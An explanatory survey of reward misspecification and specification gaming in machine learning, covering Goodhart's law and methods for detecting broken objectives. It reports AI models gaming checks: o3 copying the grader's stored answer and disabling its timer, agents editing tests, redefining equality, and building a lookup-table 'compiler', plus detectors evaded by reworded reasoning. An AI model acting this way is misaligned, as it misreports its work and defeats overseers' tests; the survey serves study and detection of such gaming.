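# What to do when the objective is broken: specification problems in machine learning research

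## What an objective is and the ways it can be wrong

In machine learning, an objective is the quantity that a training procedure makes as large or as small as it can. Engineers usually choose a model with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a formula that scores the model's behavior, rather than writing out rules for that behavior. The training procedure then changes the parameters a little at a time to improve the score. Aspects of the behavior that don't affect the score have no influence on these changes, so if the formula leaves out something the designers care about, training can produce a system that scores very well but does the wrong thing.

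Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use "specification" to mean conveying to a system what its designers want. A few tasks are easy to describe precisely, but for most, designers have to settle for a simplified stand-in, and a good one is harder to find for more difficult tasks.

### Three kinds of objective

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples labeled with the right answer. To decide whether a tile in a CAPTCHA test contains a traffic light, for example, the model takes in the pixels and outputs a probability. A formula called the loss compares that probability with the correct label and returns a larger number for a worse guess. The training procedure works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. Even here the loss is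 a stand-in for what the designers want, because it covers only the images someone collected and they want a model that classifies any image correctly. Rudner and Toner count it among the good stand-ins and observe that machine learning has advanced most on tasks where good ones are easy to find.

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a program that plays a game, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The reward measures how well things went but doesn't identify which action would have been right. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. The value of a policy is the total reward it earns in one run of the task, averaged over many runs, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. Training raises this value by trial and error, making actions that led to high totals more likely.

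Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so the developers of language models build something that scores answers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out the usual recipe. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. The language model now plays the part of the policy, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximize

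average reward-model score − β × KL divergence from the starting model.

The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution of outputs has moved from its starting distribution, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Some developers have another AI model make the comparisons. Others replace the reward model with an automatic grader, such as unit tests for a program or a checker for the final answer to a math problem. Wang and colleagues see a weakness in each of these methods: a reward model reduces many people's varied judgments to a single number, an AI judge passes on its own biases, and an answer checker gives full marks to a correct guess even if its reasoning is made up.

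### The intended goal U and the proxy V

Let U be how well a policy achieves the intended goal, and V its score on the proxy, the measurable quantity that training optimizes instead. A computer can calculate V, but calculating U is usually impossible or takes too many resources to use in training, which is why training uses a proxy. V is misspecified when a change to the policy can raise V while lowering U.

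Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this a formal version. They call V hackable with respect to U if there are two policies, π₁ and π₂, such that

V(π₂) > V(π₁) and U(π₂) < U(π₁).

One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns a reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0 and is worth 2. The worse job gets the higher reward. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, this reversal cannot happen, though two jobs may tie in reward or in value to the owner, but not both. An incomplete proxy reward can therefore be harmless, but whether it is depends on small changes in the numbers.

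The general result is much stricter. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the set of policies includes every policy that chooses at random between actions, V is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as U does, or if one of the two is constant and so ranks nothing. Almost every proxy in use fails this condition. Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), object that the definition is too restrictive to be useful and that it also covers cases nobody would call hacking, such as a reward equal to minus U, which is bad to optimize but was never a proxy for U. Their own definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates in a formula, requires that V correlate with U under some reference policy. Hacking then means that the best policy by V has a lower U than the reference policy. The objection seems right for practical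 purposes. Skalse and colleagues' condition shows that a loss is possible somewhere among all policies, which a researcher can nearly always assume. The later definition tests whether optimizing V leaves the system worse than it was before, although applying it requires some way to measure U.

### The boat race

The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They trained a reinforcement learning agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points only for hitting targets beside the route, not for progress along the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, so it included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

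V was the game score, and U was finishing the race fast. The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a wide circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but none of this affected V. Its average score was 20 percent above that of human players, and higher than any boat could get by completing the course normally.

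In the definition's terms, π₁ finishes the race, π₂ circles in the lagoon, and V and U rank them in opposite orders. More training on the same score would not have fixed the problem, since finishing scored less than circling.

The usual term for such behavior is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article, as satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected around 60 cases by then. They attribute the boat race to reward shaping, which gives small rewards along the way because a single reward at the finish line is hard to learn from. Shaping can change which policy is best, as it did here. The meaning of a related term, reward hacking, is less settled. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) note in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*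 that some writers use it only for exploits of the reward during training, while others use it for any exploit of a scoring rule, even by a model that has finished training.

### Where the error enters

Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" to include the training environment as well as the reward. A mistake in any part of the specification can make V differ from U.

Sometimes the designers choose the wrong quantity. In a robotics task that Krakovna and colleagues describe, the designers wanted the agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. The measurement was accurate and the program ran as written, but height alone was the wrong thing to reward. Predictive models have the same problem when their designers pick the wrong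 target variable, as when a résumé screener learns to predict whom a company hired in the past instead of who would do the job well.

The designers can also choose a sensible quantity and measure it badly. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built such a case from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. A language model gets three turns to write a program that passes a set of unit tests, one of which expects an incorrect output. Passing tests is a reasonable measure of a correct program, but in this setting only an incorrect program can pass them all. The instructions told the model that it could decline to submit anything. Even so, the version with easy problems was among the three settings, out of eight, where the tested models exploited the flaw most often.

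A third source is loopholes in the code or the environment, which can be very small. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so that training pushed the model toward whatever scored worst. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, which kept the text close to natural language, so the model produced fluent text that was as bad as possible. Simulators have bugs too. Krakovna and colleagues cite a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute the failure to the designer's unstated belief about the simulator's physics, and they expect such beliefs to multiply as tasks become too complex to check in every detail.

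When a reward model learns from people, their mistakes become part of V. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object while evaluators judged its attempts through a camera. The agent learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked to the evaluators like a grasp. A learned reward can also go wrong when no one is fooled. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, relays OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and it scored outputs that mentioned goblins and the like above similar outputs that did not. Models trained on it learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used those models' outputs to fine-tune new ones.

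Finally, the training situations may leave out cases that matter. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) cites a user's experiment with GPT-3, an early large language model trained to predict the next word of text from the web. When asked which colorless green ideas sleep furiously, it confidently gave a nonsensical answer. Its designers presumably wanted it to point out that the question made no sense, but the objective did not specify this. Another user got better replies by putting examples of suitable responses in the prompt, though many nonsense questions still received nonsense answers. A related failure, goal misgeneralization, can occur even when the training reward is correct, if the policy learns to pursue something that only coincided with that reward during training.

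### Goodhart's law

Economists met this problem earlier. In 1975, Charles Goodhart wrote of British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that produce this effect.

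- Regressional: V is U plus noise, so choosing whatever has the highest V also chooses favorable noise.
- Extremal: V tracks U over the ordinary range, and the relationship breaks down where V is extreme.
- Causal: V and U go together without V producing U, so pushing V up directly leaves U behind.
- Adversarial: someone with a different goal knows that V is the target, and arranges for high V to serve that goal instead.

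Garrabrant's announcement of the paper, MIRI's *New paper* (2018), illustrates them with basketball. (It swaps the letters, using V for the true goal and U for the proxy.) Height correlates with skill, but a random seven-footer would probably lose to the best player, who is shorter. The tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk. Someone who hopes to grow taller by practicing basketball has the causation backwards. A player who knows that scouts select on height can lie about their height.

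For language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as a possible example of the causal variant. If informative answers are both longer and better, a reward model may learn to score length, and training against it then yields longer answers that are no more informative. The boat race looks closest to the extremal variant. Players who race probably cover more of the course when they hit more targets, but they do nothing like what the boat did in the lagoon.

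The harm from Goodhart's law depends on how the errors in V are distributed. Suppose, as an example of the regressional case, that V = U + noise, where U and the noise are independent and follow bell curves with mean zero and equal spread. A policy that scores V = 4 then has an expected U of 2, and one that scores V = 8 has an expected U of 4. V exaggerates U, but choosing a higher V still gets a higher U on average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works through the same model with other error distributions. If very large errors are rare, as with a bell curve, the effect stays weak. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than U has, the highest values of V come mostly from enormous errors. V and U are then negatively correlated among those top scores, so stronger optimization makes the result worse. You can't tell much about which case applies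 from an average error rate for V, because that depends on the few largest errors.

### A bad objective or a weak optimizer

A system can also fail when its objective is correct. Rudner and Toner distinguish the ideal specification, which is what the designers want, from the design specification, which is the objective they wrote, and the revealed specification, which is what the system does. For a robot that moves a mug, the ideal specification is that the mug ends up in the right place, on time, with nothing broken. The design specification might be a formula that penalizes slowness, a wrong final position and coming too close to other objects. The objective is misspecified if a robot can satisfy that formula and still break things. If the formula is fine but the robot never learns to satisfy it, the optimizer has failed.

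Such failures are common. Even a simple objective is hard to learn when success takes a long time or many decisions in sequence, and Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often settles on policies that are far from the best available. U is low in both situations, so we need to look at V to distinguish them. If the boat had bumped along the shore and scored almost nothing, the natural remedy would have been more training or a better algorithm. But it outscored human players, so Krakovna and colleagues are right to blame the specification, not the learning algorithm. They add that the circling boat is even a good result for someone who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximize a score.

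A low V does not show that the objective is correct. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a weak algorithm may miss a loophole that a stronger one would find, and so stay closer to what the designers meant. Skalse and colleagues show how abruptly this can change with an example from HalfCheetah, a widely used simulated running task, in which a better-optimized agent began to cartwheel and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

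The line between objective and optimizer is also somewhat blurry. Kenton and colleagues count the choice of training algorithm as part of the specification, because two algorithms given the same reward can learn different policies even when both work as intended. Their example is an agent that people sometimes interrupt. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, converges to a policy that ignores the possibility of interruption, while the closely related SARSA does not. A designer who wants the agent to ignore interruptions but picks SARSA has therefore made a specification error, even if the reward is correct.

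## How to tell that the objective is broken

A broken objective is easy to overlook because the score that training optimizes keeps going up. To notice the fault, a researcher needs evidence about U that doesn't come from V. This section gives the five main ways to get it, in roughly the order worth trying them, starting with those that require only a second measurement and some reading. The later ones require new tests, or a detector that has its own error rates.

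### Track a gold measure beside the proxy

The most direct check is to score the policy at intervals on a gold measure and plot the results alongside the proxy scores. A gold measure is a more trusted, and usually more expensive, measure of the intended goal. If the proxy score rises while the gold score falls, the objective is broken, whatever the mechanism.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) compared proxy rewards with true rewards in four simulated reinforcement learning tasks: driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they wrote a true reward and at least one flawed proxy, nine proxies in all. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, others replaced one consideration with another that sounds equivalent,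 and one measured traffic speed only near a merge. They trained agents on the proxy alone, varied the size of their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and recorded both rewards.

With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those cases it fell abruptly. One of the four involves cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true reward penalizes long commutes, while the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge while slowing the other traffic only slightly. Larger ones learned to stop their cars on the ramp. The highway traffic was much heavier and no longer had to slow down for merging cars, so average speed rose even though the people on the ramp were stuck.

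Extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted this, so it makes sense to repeat the gold measurement whenever the model or the training budget grows. A steady V does not rule out a broken objective either. When Pan and colleagues let a traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward dropped. In Riverraid, longer training on one proxy first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one, so a single early check would have missed the problem.

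The method took Pan and colleagues almost no effort, because they had written the true reward as a formula. Elsewhere the gold measure may be an expert's judgment or a field trial, which is too expensive to repeat often. The method also misses anything the gold measure leaves out. And because the gold measure is normally an average, it can hide a few badly gamed runs among many that weren't gamed.

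### Read the highest-scoring runs

If gaming the objective raises scores, gamed runs should be concentrated among the highest-scoring ones, where someone can find them by reading those runs. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by METR, an organization that tests frontier AI models, describes an example of this approach. METR was evaluating o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. Its staff picked out runs with anomalously high scores and reviewed them by hand.

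One task was to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics chip, whose output the grader compared with a known correct answer. The program o3 wrote searched the grader's memory for the answer that the grader had already calculated, and returned that. It also switched off the synchronization that the grader needed to measure the running time, so the result seemed to arrive almost instantly.

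Checking the highest-scoring runs finds only gaming that succeeded. In the three groups of tasks where METR found gamed runs at the top, it then read every run and found far more cases, because many attempts had failed. Checking high scores also doesn't help when scores have a low ceiling. Many tasks in HCAST, another set of METR's tasks, are pass or fail, so a gamed run gets the same score as any other success. For HCAST, METR had another model flag suspicious transcripts, which its staff then reviewed.

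By this count, o3 gamed 0.7 percent of its HCAST runs. The rate on RE-Bench was more than 43 times as high, and on one RE-Bench task o3 eventually gamed every run. METR suggests that the difference may come from RE-Bench letting the model see the whole scoring function, although the tasks may also be harder and the surrounding software was different. A gaming rate therefore depends on both the model and the test, and a rate measured on one test shouldn't be assumed to hold on another.

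METR also compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two gamed runs. The flagging model found two more, and the high-score method found one other, for a total of five known cases. The high-score method therefore found three cases and the flagging model found four. A standard way to estimate a total from two overlapping counts gives 3 × 4 ÷ 2 = 6, or one case that neither method found. This estimate is little better than a guess with numbers this small, but the same calculation is useful on larger samples if the two methods make their mistakes independently.

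Detecting a broken objective mostly takes expert time. Telling a clever optimization from a hack can require familiarity with the task and a careful reading of the code, and some cases remain ambiguous. On one task, o3 often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that it is unclear whether trying to read nonexistent answers is cheating.

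A researcher who finds gamed runs may suspect that the instructions were unclear. METR tested this on one RE-Bench task by adding a sentence or two to the prompt and running o3 20 times with each version. MIRI reproduces the share of runs in which o3 set out to game the task:

| Addition to the prompt | Share of runs gamed |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
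| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Each run accounts for five percentage points here, so the differences between the rows mean little, but no wording came close to stopping the behavior. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its gaming plans followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered yes, so misunderstanding may explain part of the gaming, though clearly not all of it.

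### Compare visible tests with held-out tests

A team that has only automatic tests can still get a second measurement by keeping some of them back. The policy trains or searches against the visible tests, and the team scores the final result on the hidden ones. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built a benchmark around the difference:

gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests.

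The benchmark has 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each visible test covers one feature from a written specification. The held-out tests combine those features as a user would, without adding requirements. For a database, separate visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a held-out test may use all three in one query. A program that meets the specification should pass both sets.

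Almost every agent came close to a perfect visible score, but held-out scores varied widely. The gap between the two scores tended to be larger on larger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though program length explains only about a fifth of the variation. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

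In the most blatant case, an agent produced a C compiler that didn't compile anything. The agent ran the visible test programs through a real compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program to look them up. This program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a genuine compiler, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The search procedure kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

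Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature as a separate piece of code, and the pieces failed when a test combined them. One database built this way passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues count any case where the visible score exceeds the held-out score as reward hacking. That seems too broad if the term is meant to describe the agent's behavior, because an honest but mediocre programmer would leave a gap too. The distinction doesn't matter for judging whether the tests are a sound objective, since a high visible score overstated the program's quality whether or not the agent meant to exploit the tests.

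The gap depends on what the held-out tests contain. Zhao and colleagues also examined a C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision, with a respected suite of over 900 test programs as the target. The compiler passed that whole suite, but on SpecBench it passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones. The difference arose almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs it should have rejected. The original suite contained only valid programs, so holding back a random part of it would not have exposed the flaw. Held-out tests need to cover different kinds of cases from the visible ones, and even then a gap of zero doesn't prove that the program is correct.

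In an earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents optimized small graphics-chip programs for their speed in isolation. The hidden measure was how fast a full model trained using those programs. The gap between the success rates on the two measures grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps of optimization to 57.8 after 100, so the gap is worth computing throughout a run instead of only at the end.

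Writing good hidden tests is the main expense. SpecBench has 2,783 hidden tests and 1,779 visible ones. Model access for its experiments cost $38,904 for about 2,000 runs, or roughly $19 a run.

### Set tasks that cannot be solved honestly

A gap between two sets of tests can come from gaming or from lack of skill. A researcher can tell them apart by making honest success impossible, so that every pass is gaming. The LiveCodeBench setting in the previous section does this with an incorrect unit test.

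Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, turned the idea into a general procedure. They started from 103 LiveCodeBench problems and 349 SWE-bench tasks, which involve fixing real bugs in open-source software. They then had a language model edit the tests to contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, it changed one expected output, for example from 4 to 5. In the "conflicting" version, it kept the original test and added a copy with a different answer, so no ordinary program could pass both. For SWE-bench, they ran the known correct solution and an empty solution against the edited tests, and threw out any task that either passed. They instructed the model being tested to prioritize the written task over the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong.

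GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Some models edited the tests despite an instruction not to. Others wrote code that recognized a particular test, changed its answer based on how many times the test had called it, or redefined equality so that a comparison with any value returned true.

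Instructions mattered more here than in METR's experiment. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, stricter wording cut GPT-5's gaming rate from 92 percent to 1 percent and o3's from above 85 percent to 33 percent, so a gaming rate means little without the prompt that produced it. The instructions may have had more effect here because the strict prompt described the exact situation and told the model to stop and report the bad test, whereas METR's additions mostly just asked the model not to cheat. The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench, where GPT-5's rate fell only from 66 percent to 54 percent, so the complexity of the task probably matters too.

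The main advantage of impossible tasks is that nobody has to judge the transcripts, as long as the edited tests are sound. The method also takes little human work, because a language model makes the edits and the test suite does the grading. It doesn't measure how often the model games ordinary tasks, where honest work can succeed. It also misses exploits that fail and gaming that doesn't involve the tests. And a pass isn't always deliberate. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the few remaining passes seemed to come from programs written to tolerate unexpected inputs.

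### Run a detector over every transcript

A large project produces too many runs for people to read, but a language model can read them all. The usual detector is a language model prompted with a description of gaming and instructed to give each run a suspicion score. The researcher picks a threshold and reads the runs that score above it.

Impossible tasks provide a good test for detectors because a model can pass them only by violating the specification. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models review passing transcripts. The models caught 86 to 89 percent of the violations on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench. In one missed violation, the task was to stop a program from using outdated option names, but the altered test expected an outdated name. The model under test gave the outdated name priority and called this backward compatibility, and the detector accepted the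 explanation.

For a broader comparison, *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) converted eleven public datasets to a common format and ran six off-the-shelf models as detectors on 5,021 transcripts from six of the datasets. The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen gamed transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The six models scored between 0.817 and 0.962. With the same threshold for all six, they wrongly flagged between 2.2 and 35.3 percent of honest transcripts.

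Detectors did worse on the two datasets closest to real agent work, in which agents use tools over many turns. The four strongest detectors that covered all the data were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate there than on the rest, and the share of gamed runs they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues caution that these datasets also differ in length, subject and labeling, so tool use may not be the cause. Small changes to the input also affected results. For example, deleting the model's reasoning from the transcripts helped one small detector and hurt a stronger one. A team should therefore test a detector on the kind of transcript the team works with, in the exact input format it plans to use.

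A small model can detect reward hacking. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a network of about 14 million parameters on a laptop for 15 hours. The network turns a transcript into a list of 128 numbers, which a simple classifier uses to separate gamed from honest runs. On the same 442 transcripts, with the threshold set to flag 5 percent of honest runs, it caught 91 percent of gamed runs, while a GPT-5.4 judge caught 71 percent. The small network caught 83 percent when the honest set also included runs where agents had refused an instruction to cheat, which are harder to tell apart from gamed runs. The paper roughly estimates, from list prices and power use, that the network's cost per transcript is between a thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of the judge's.

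The small network relies heavily on what the agent writes about its own actions. When that text was removed, leaving only commands and their output, the network caught 9 percent of gamed runs. A second network, trained without the text from the start, caught 23 percent. Changing a single word fragment in an artificial input raised the estimated probability of gaming from 0.3 percent to 88 percent. Belenky and colleagues also had another model rewrite the reasoning in 30 gamed transcripts in neutral language, and the small network then missed 7 of them. It looks useful for sorting large numbers of transcripts from agents that describe their exploits openly, but it would be a poor safeguard against an agent that doesn't.

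### Why most flagged runs can be honest

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when gaming is rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of a project's 1,000 runs are gamed, and that the detector catches 90 percent of gamed runs and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones. It would flag 18 gamed runs and 49 honest ones.

| | Gamed | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
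| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 67 flagged runs, only 18, or 27 percent, are gamed. If 0.7 percent of all runs were gamed, as METR found for o3 on HCAST, only about 11 percent of flagged runs would be. Lowering the false alarm rate helps a lot. With the 2.2 percent rate of the most careful detector in RH-Detect and the same 90 percent catch rate, 45 percent of flagged runs in the original example would be gamed. Detector studies can make detectors look more accurate than they would be in practice because their datasets often contain similar numbers of gamed and honest transcripts.

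It would be a mistake, then, to report the flagged share as the gaming rate. Here the detector flags 6.7 percent of runs, more than three times the true 2 percent. If both error rates are known, a simple correction recovers the true figure:

(flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate) = (6.7 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) = 2 percent.

When the flagged share is close to the false alarm rate, a small error in either one can exceed the difference between them, so someone still has to read the flagged runs. That reading is likely to be the main expense. Belenky and colleagues roughly estimate that a frontier model costs about a cent per transcript. At that rate, scanning 1,000 runs costs around $10, while checking 67 of them by hand could take days.

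Someone also needs to read a sample of the unflagged runs to learn what the detector misses. In one small check, OpenAI ran METR's detector on the private reasoning behind 2,752 of METR's past requests to o3, then gave METR the 15 with the highest scores and 10 random ones from the rest. METR confirmed that the flagged ones contained reasoning about reward hacking. But ten random ones are too few to show much about what the detector misses. In the example above, only 2 of the 933 unflagged runs are gamed, so a random sample of ten would almost certainly contain neither.

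### Do more capable models game more?

How often to repeat these checks depends partly on whether more capable models exploit broken objectives more, and the evidence on that is mixed. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, larger networks often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally gamed impossible tasks more, although newer Claude models did so less than an older one. But Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps on SpecBench, though never zero.

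MIRI relays further results, which are inconclusive. Cursor, a maker of coding software, found that more capable models generally game more, except for GPT models. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model METR had run in the same setup. Kunvar Thaman built a benchmark and found large differences between models, including some that behaved well on standard tasks but began gaming on harder versions. But Zhong and colleagues found the opposite effect of difficulty, with models gaming the impossible version of a task more often when the original was easier.

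Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each test rewards. On SpecBench, a correct program passes all the visible tests, so a more skilled model can reach the top score honestly. On an impossible task, honest work always fails, and extra skill only makes it easier to find an exploit. The highway merge is similar, because stopping the cars earned a higher proxy reward than merging them properly. If this is right, greater capability should reduce gaming where honest work can earn full marks and increase it where gaming scores higher, unless the developer has trained the model not to game. No study here tests that explanation directly. It makes sense to rerun the checks for each new model, because it could game more or less than its predecessor.

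### Predicting the onset before training

All of these checks require runs to examine. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to forecast when gaming will take over a training run before the run starts. They define the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's sampled answers are gamed. How often the model games before training was not enough to predict the onset. Some models with a higher initial rate reached it later, and the same starting model could reach it at very different times depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers sampled per problem.

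SimHack replaces the language model with a much simpler simulation. For each training problem i it stores three probabilities, Sᵢ: that an answer is correct, gamed or something else. It gets the starting values by sampling answers from the untrained policy. Each simulated step then has two parts. SimHack first draws a batch of answers B from the current probabilities, for the problems that come next in the planned order. It then updates the probabilities for every problem, in simplified form by the rule

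new S ∝ α(B) × old S + β(B).

The factor α strengthens or weakens behavior that a problem already tends to produce. The term β adds new tendencies, including ones that spread from other problems, so a gamed answer to one problem can make gaming more likely on the others. SimHack estimates both from a few real training runs on the same set of problems. The draws are random, so repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onset times.

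In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted the onset of gaming for eight training plans on a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 percent on average, and the predicted order of the plans correlated with the real one at 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. Estimates from five real runs of each plan were less accurate, with an average error of 23.5 percent and a correlation of 0.67, because the onset varies widely from run to run. They also used SimHack to choose four orderings of the training problems. In real training, gaming set in 96.6 percent later on average with these orderings than with four ordinary ones.

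These results are promising, but the test covered only two sizes of one model family, Qwen3, and two loopholes in programming tasks. Deng and colleagues knew both loopholes in advance and had a rule for labeling every answer. SimHack can't forecast an exploit that nobody has found yet, because the runs it learns from would contain no labeled examples of it.

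## Finding which part is at fault

A system's bad behavior doesn't by itself show whether to repair the objective or the optimizer, but scoring a few outputs against the objective often does.

### Score a good output and the bad one

*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018), a guide to running machine learning projects, describes the optimization verification test. It works for any system that scores outputs with a formula and searches approximately for the best one. The researcher takes a bad output, finds a better one for the same input, and scores both with the system's objective.

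Ng's main example is speech recognition. Someone says "I love machine learning" and the system writes "I love robots." To choose a sentence, the system estimates how likely each candidate is to be the correct transcription. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sentences, so the system can't score them all. It uses beam search, which keeps only a few top candidates at each step. The mistake means that either the search dropped the correct sentence or the probability estimates were wrong.

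Suppose, with invented numbers, that "I love robots" scored 0.12. If the correct sentence scores 0.30, the objective ranks the two correctly but the search failed to find the better one, which keeping more candidates might fix. If the correct sentence scores 0.08, even a perfect search would not have returned it, and the researcher should work on the probability estimates. Ng also counts a tie as a fault in the objective, because the correct output should score strictly higher.

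A single error is weak evidence, so Ng recommends repeating the test on many errors. If the scoring causes 95 percent of them and the search causes 5 percent, the best possible search would remove only about 5 percent.

The better output doesn't have to be the best one possible. In another of Ng's examples, a program learns to land a helicopter with its engine off, and its landings are worse than a human pilot's. The pilot's landing may not be perfect, but it is good enough to compare. Suppose the reward is

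100 − 20 × impact speed − w × distance from the target,

with speed in meters per second, distance in meters, and a weight w that the designers chose. The pilot touches down at 1 meter per second, 4 meters from the target. The program hits the ground at 2 meters per second but only half a meter away.

| | Reward if w = 5 | Reward if w = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's landing | 60 | 40 |
| Program's landing | 57.5 | 55 |

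With w = 5, the pilot's better landing also earns more reward, so the learning algorithm needs work. With w = 10, the program's worse landing earns more, so the designers have put too much weight on accuracy. The landings are the same in both columns, so watching the helicopter isn't enough to locate the fault. Since reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, it's safer to compare averages over many landings and to include every penalty used in training.

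A result in the objective's favor applies only to the outputs compared. A stronger algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one missed, so the researcher should repeat the test after improving the algorithm.

### A correct objective and the wrong goal

Ng's test can mislead when the bad output comes from a situation unlike those in training. The good output scores higher than the bad one, so according to the test the optimizer is at fault, even though the system may have scored close to the maximum on every training case. If it did, more training on the same cases would change little.

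*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes this failure in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

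In training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward. The resulting failure is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Too little training seems an unlikely cause, since *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, describes the same failure after 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels.

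Researchers can distinguish goal misgeneralization from a misspecified objective by calculating the training reward for the bad behavior in the situation where it occurred. Langosco and colleagues note that behavior due to a misspecified reward scores high on that reward, while goal misgeneralization scores low. The circling boat outscored human players, whereas the CoinRun agent earned no reward for running past the coin. The diagnosis depends on the reward as well as the behavior. If the designers had rewarded reaching the right-hand end, the agent would have run past the relocated coins in the same way but earned full reward, and the reward would have needed fixing.

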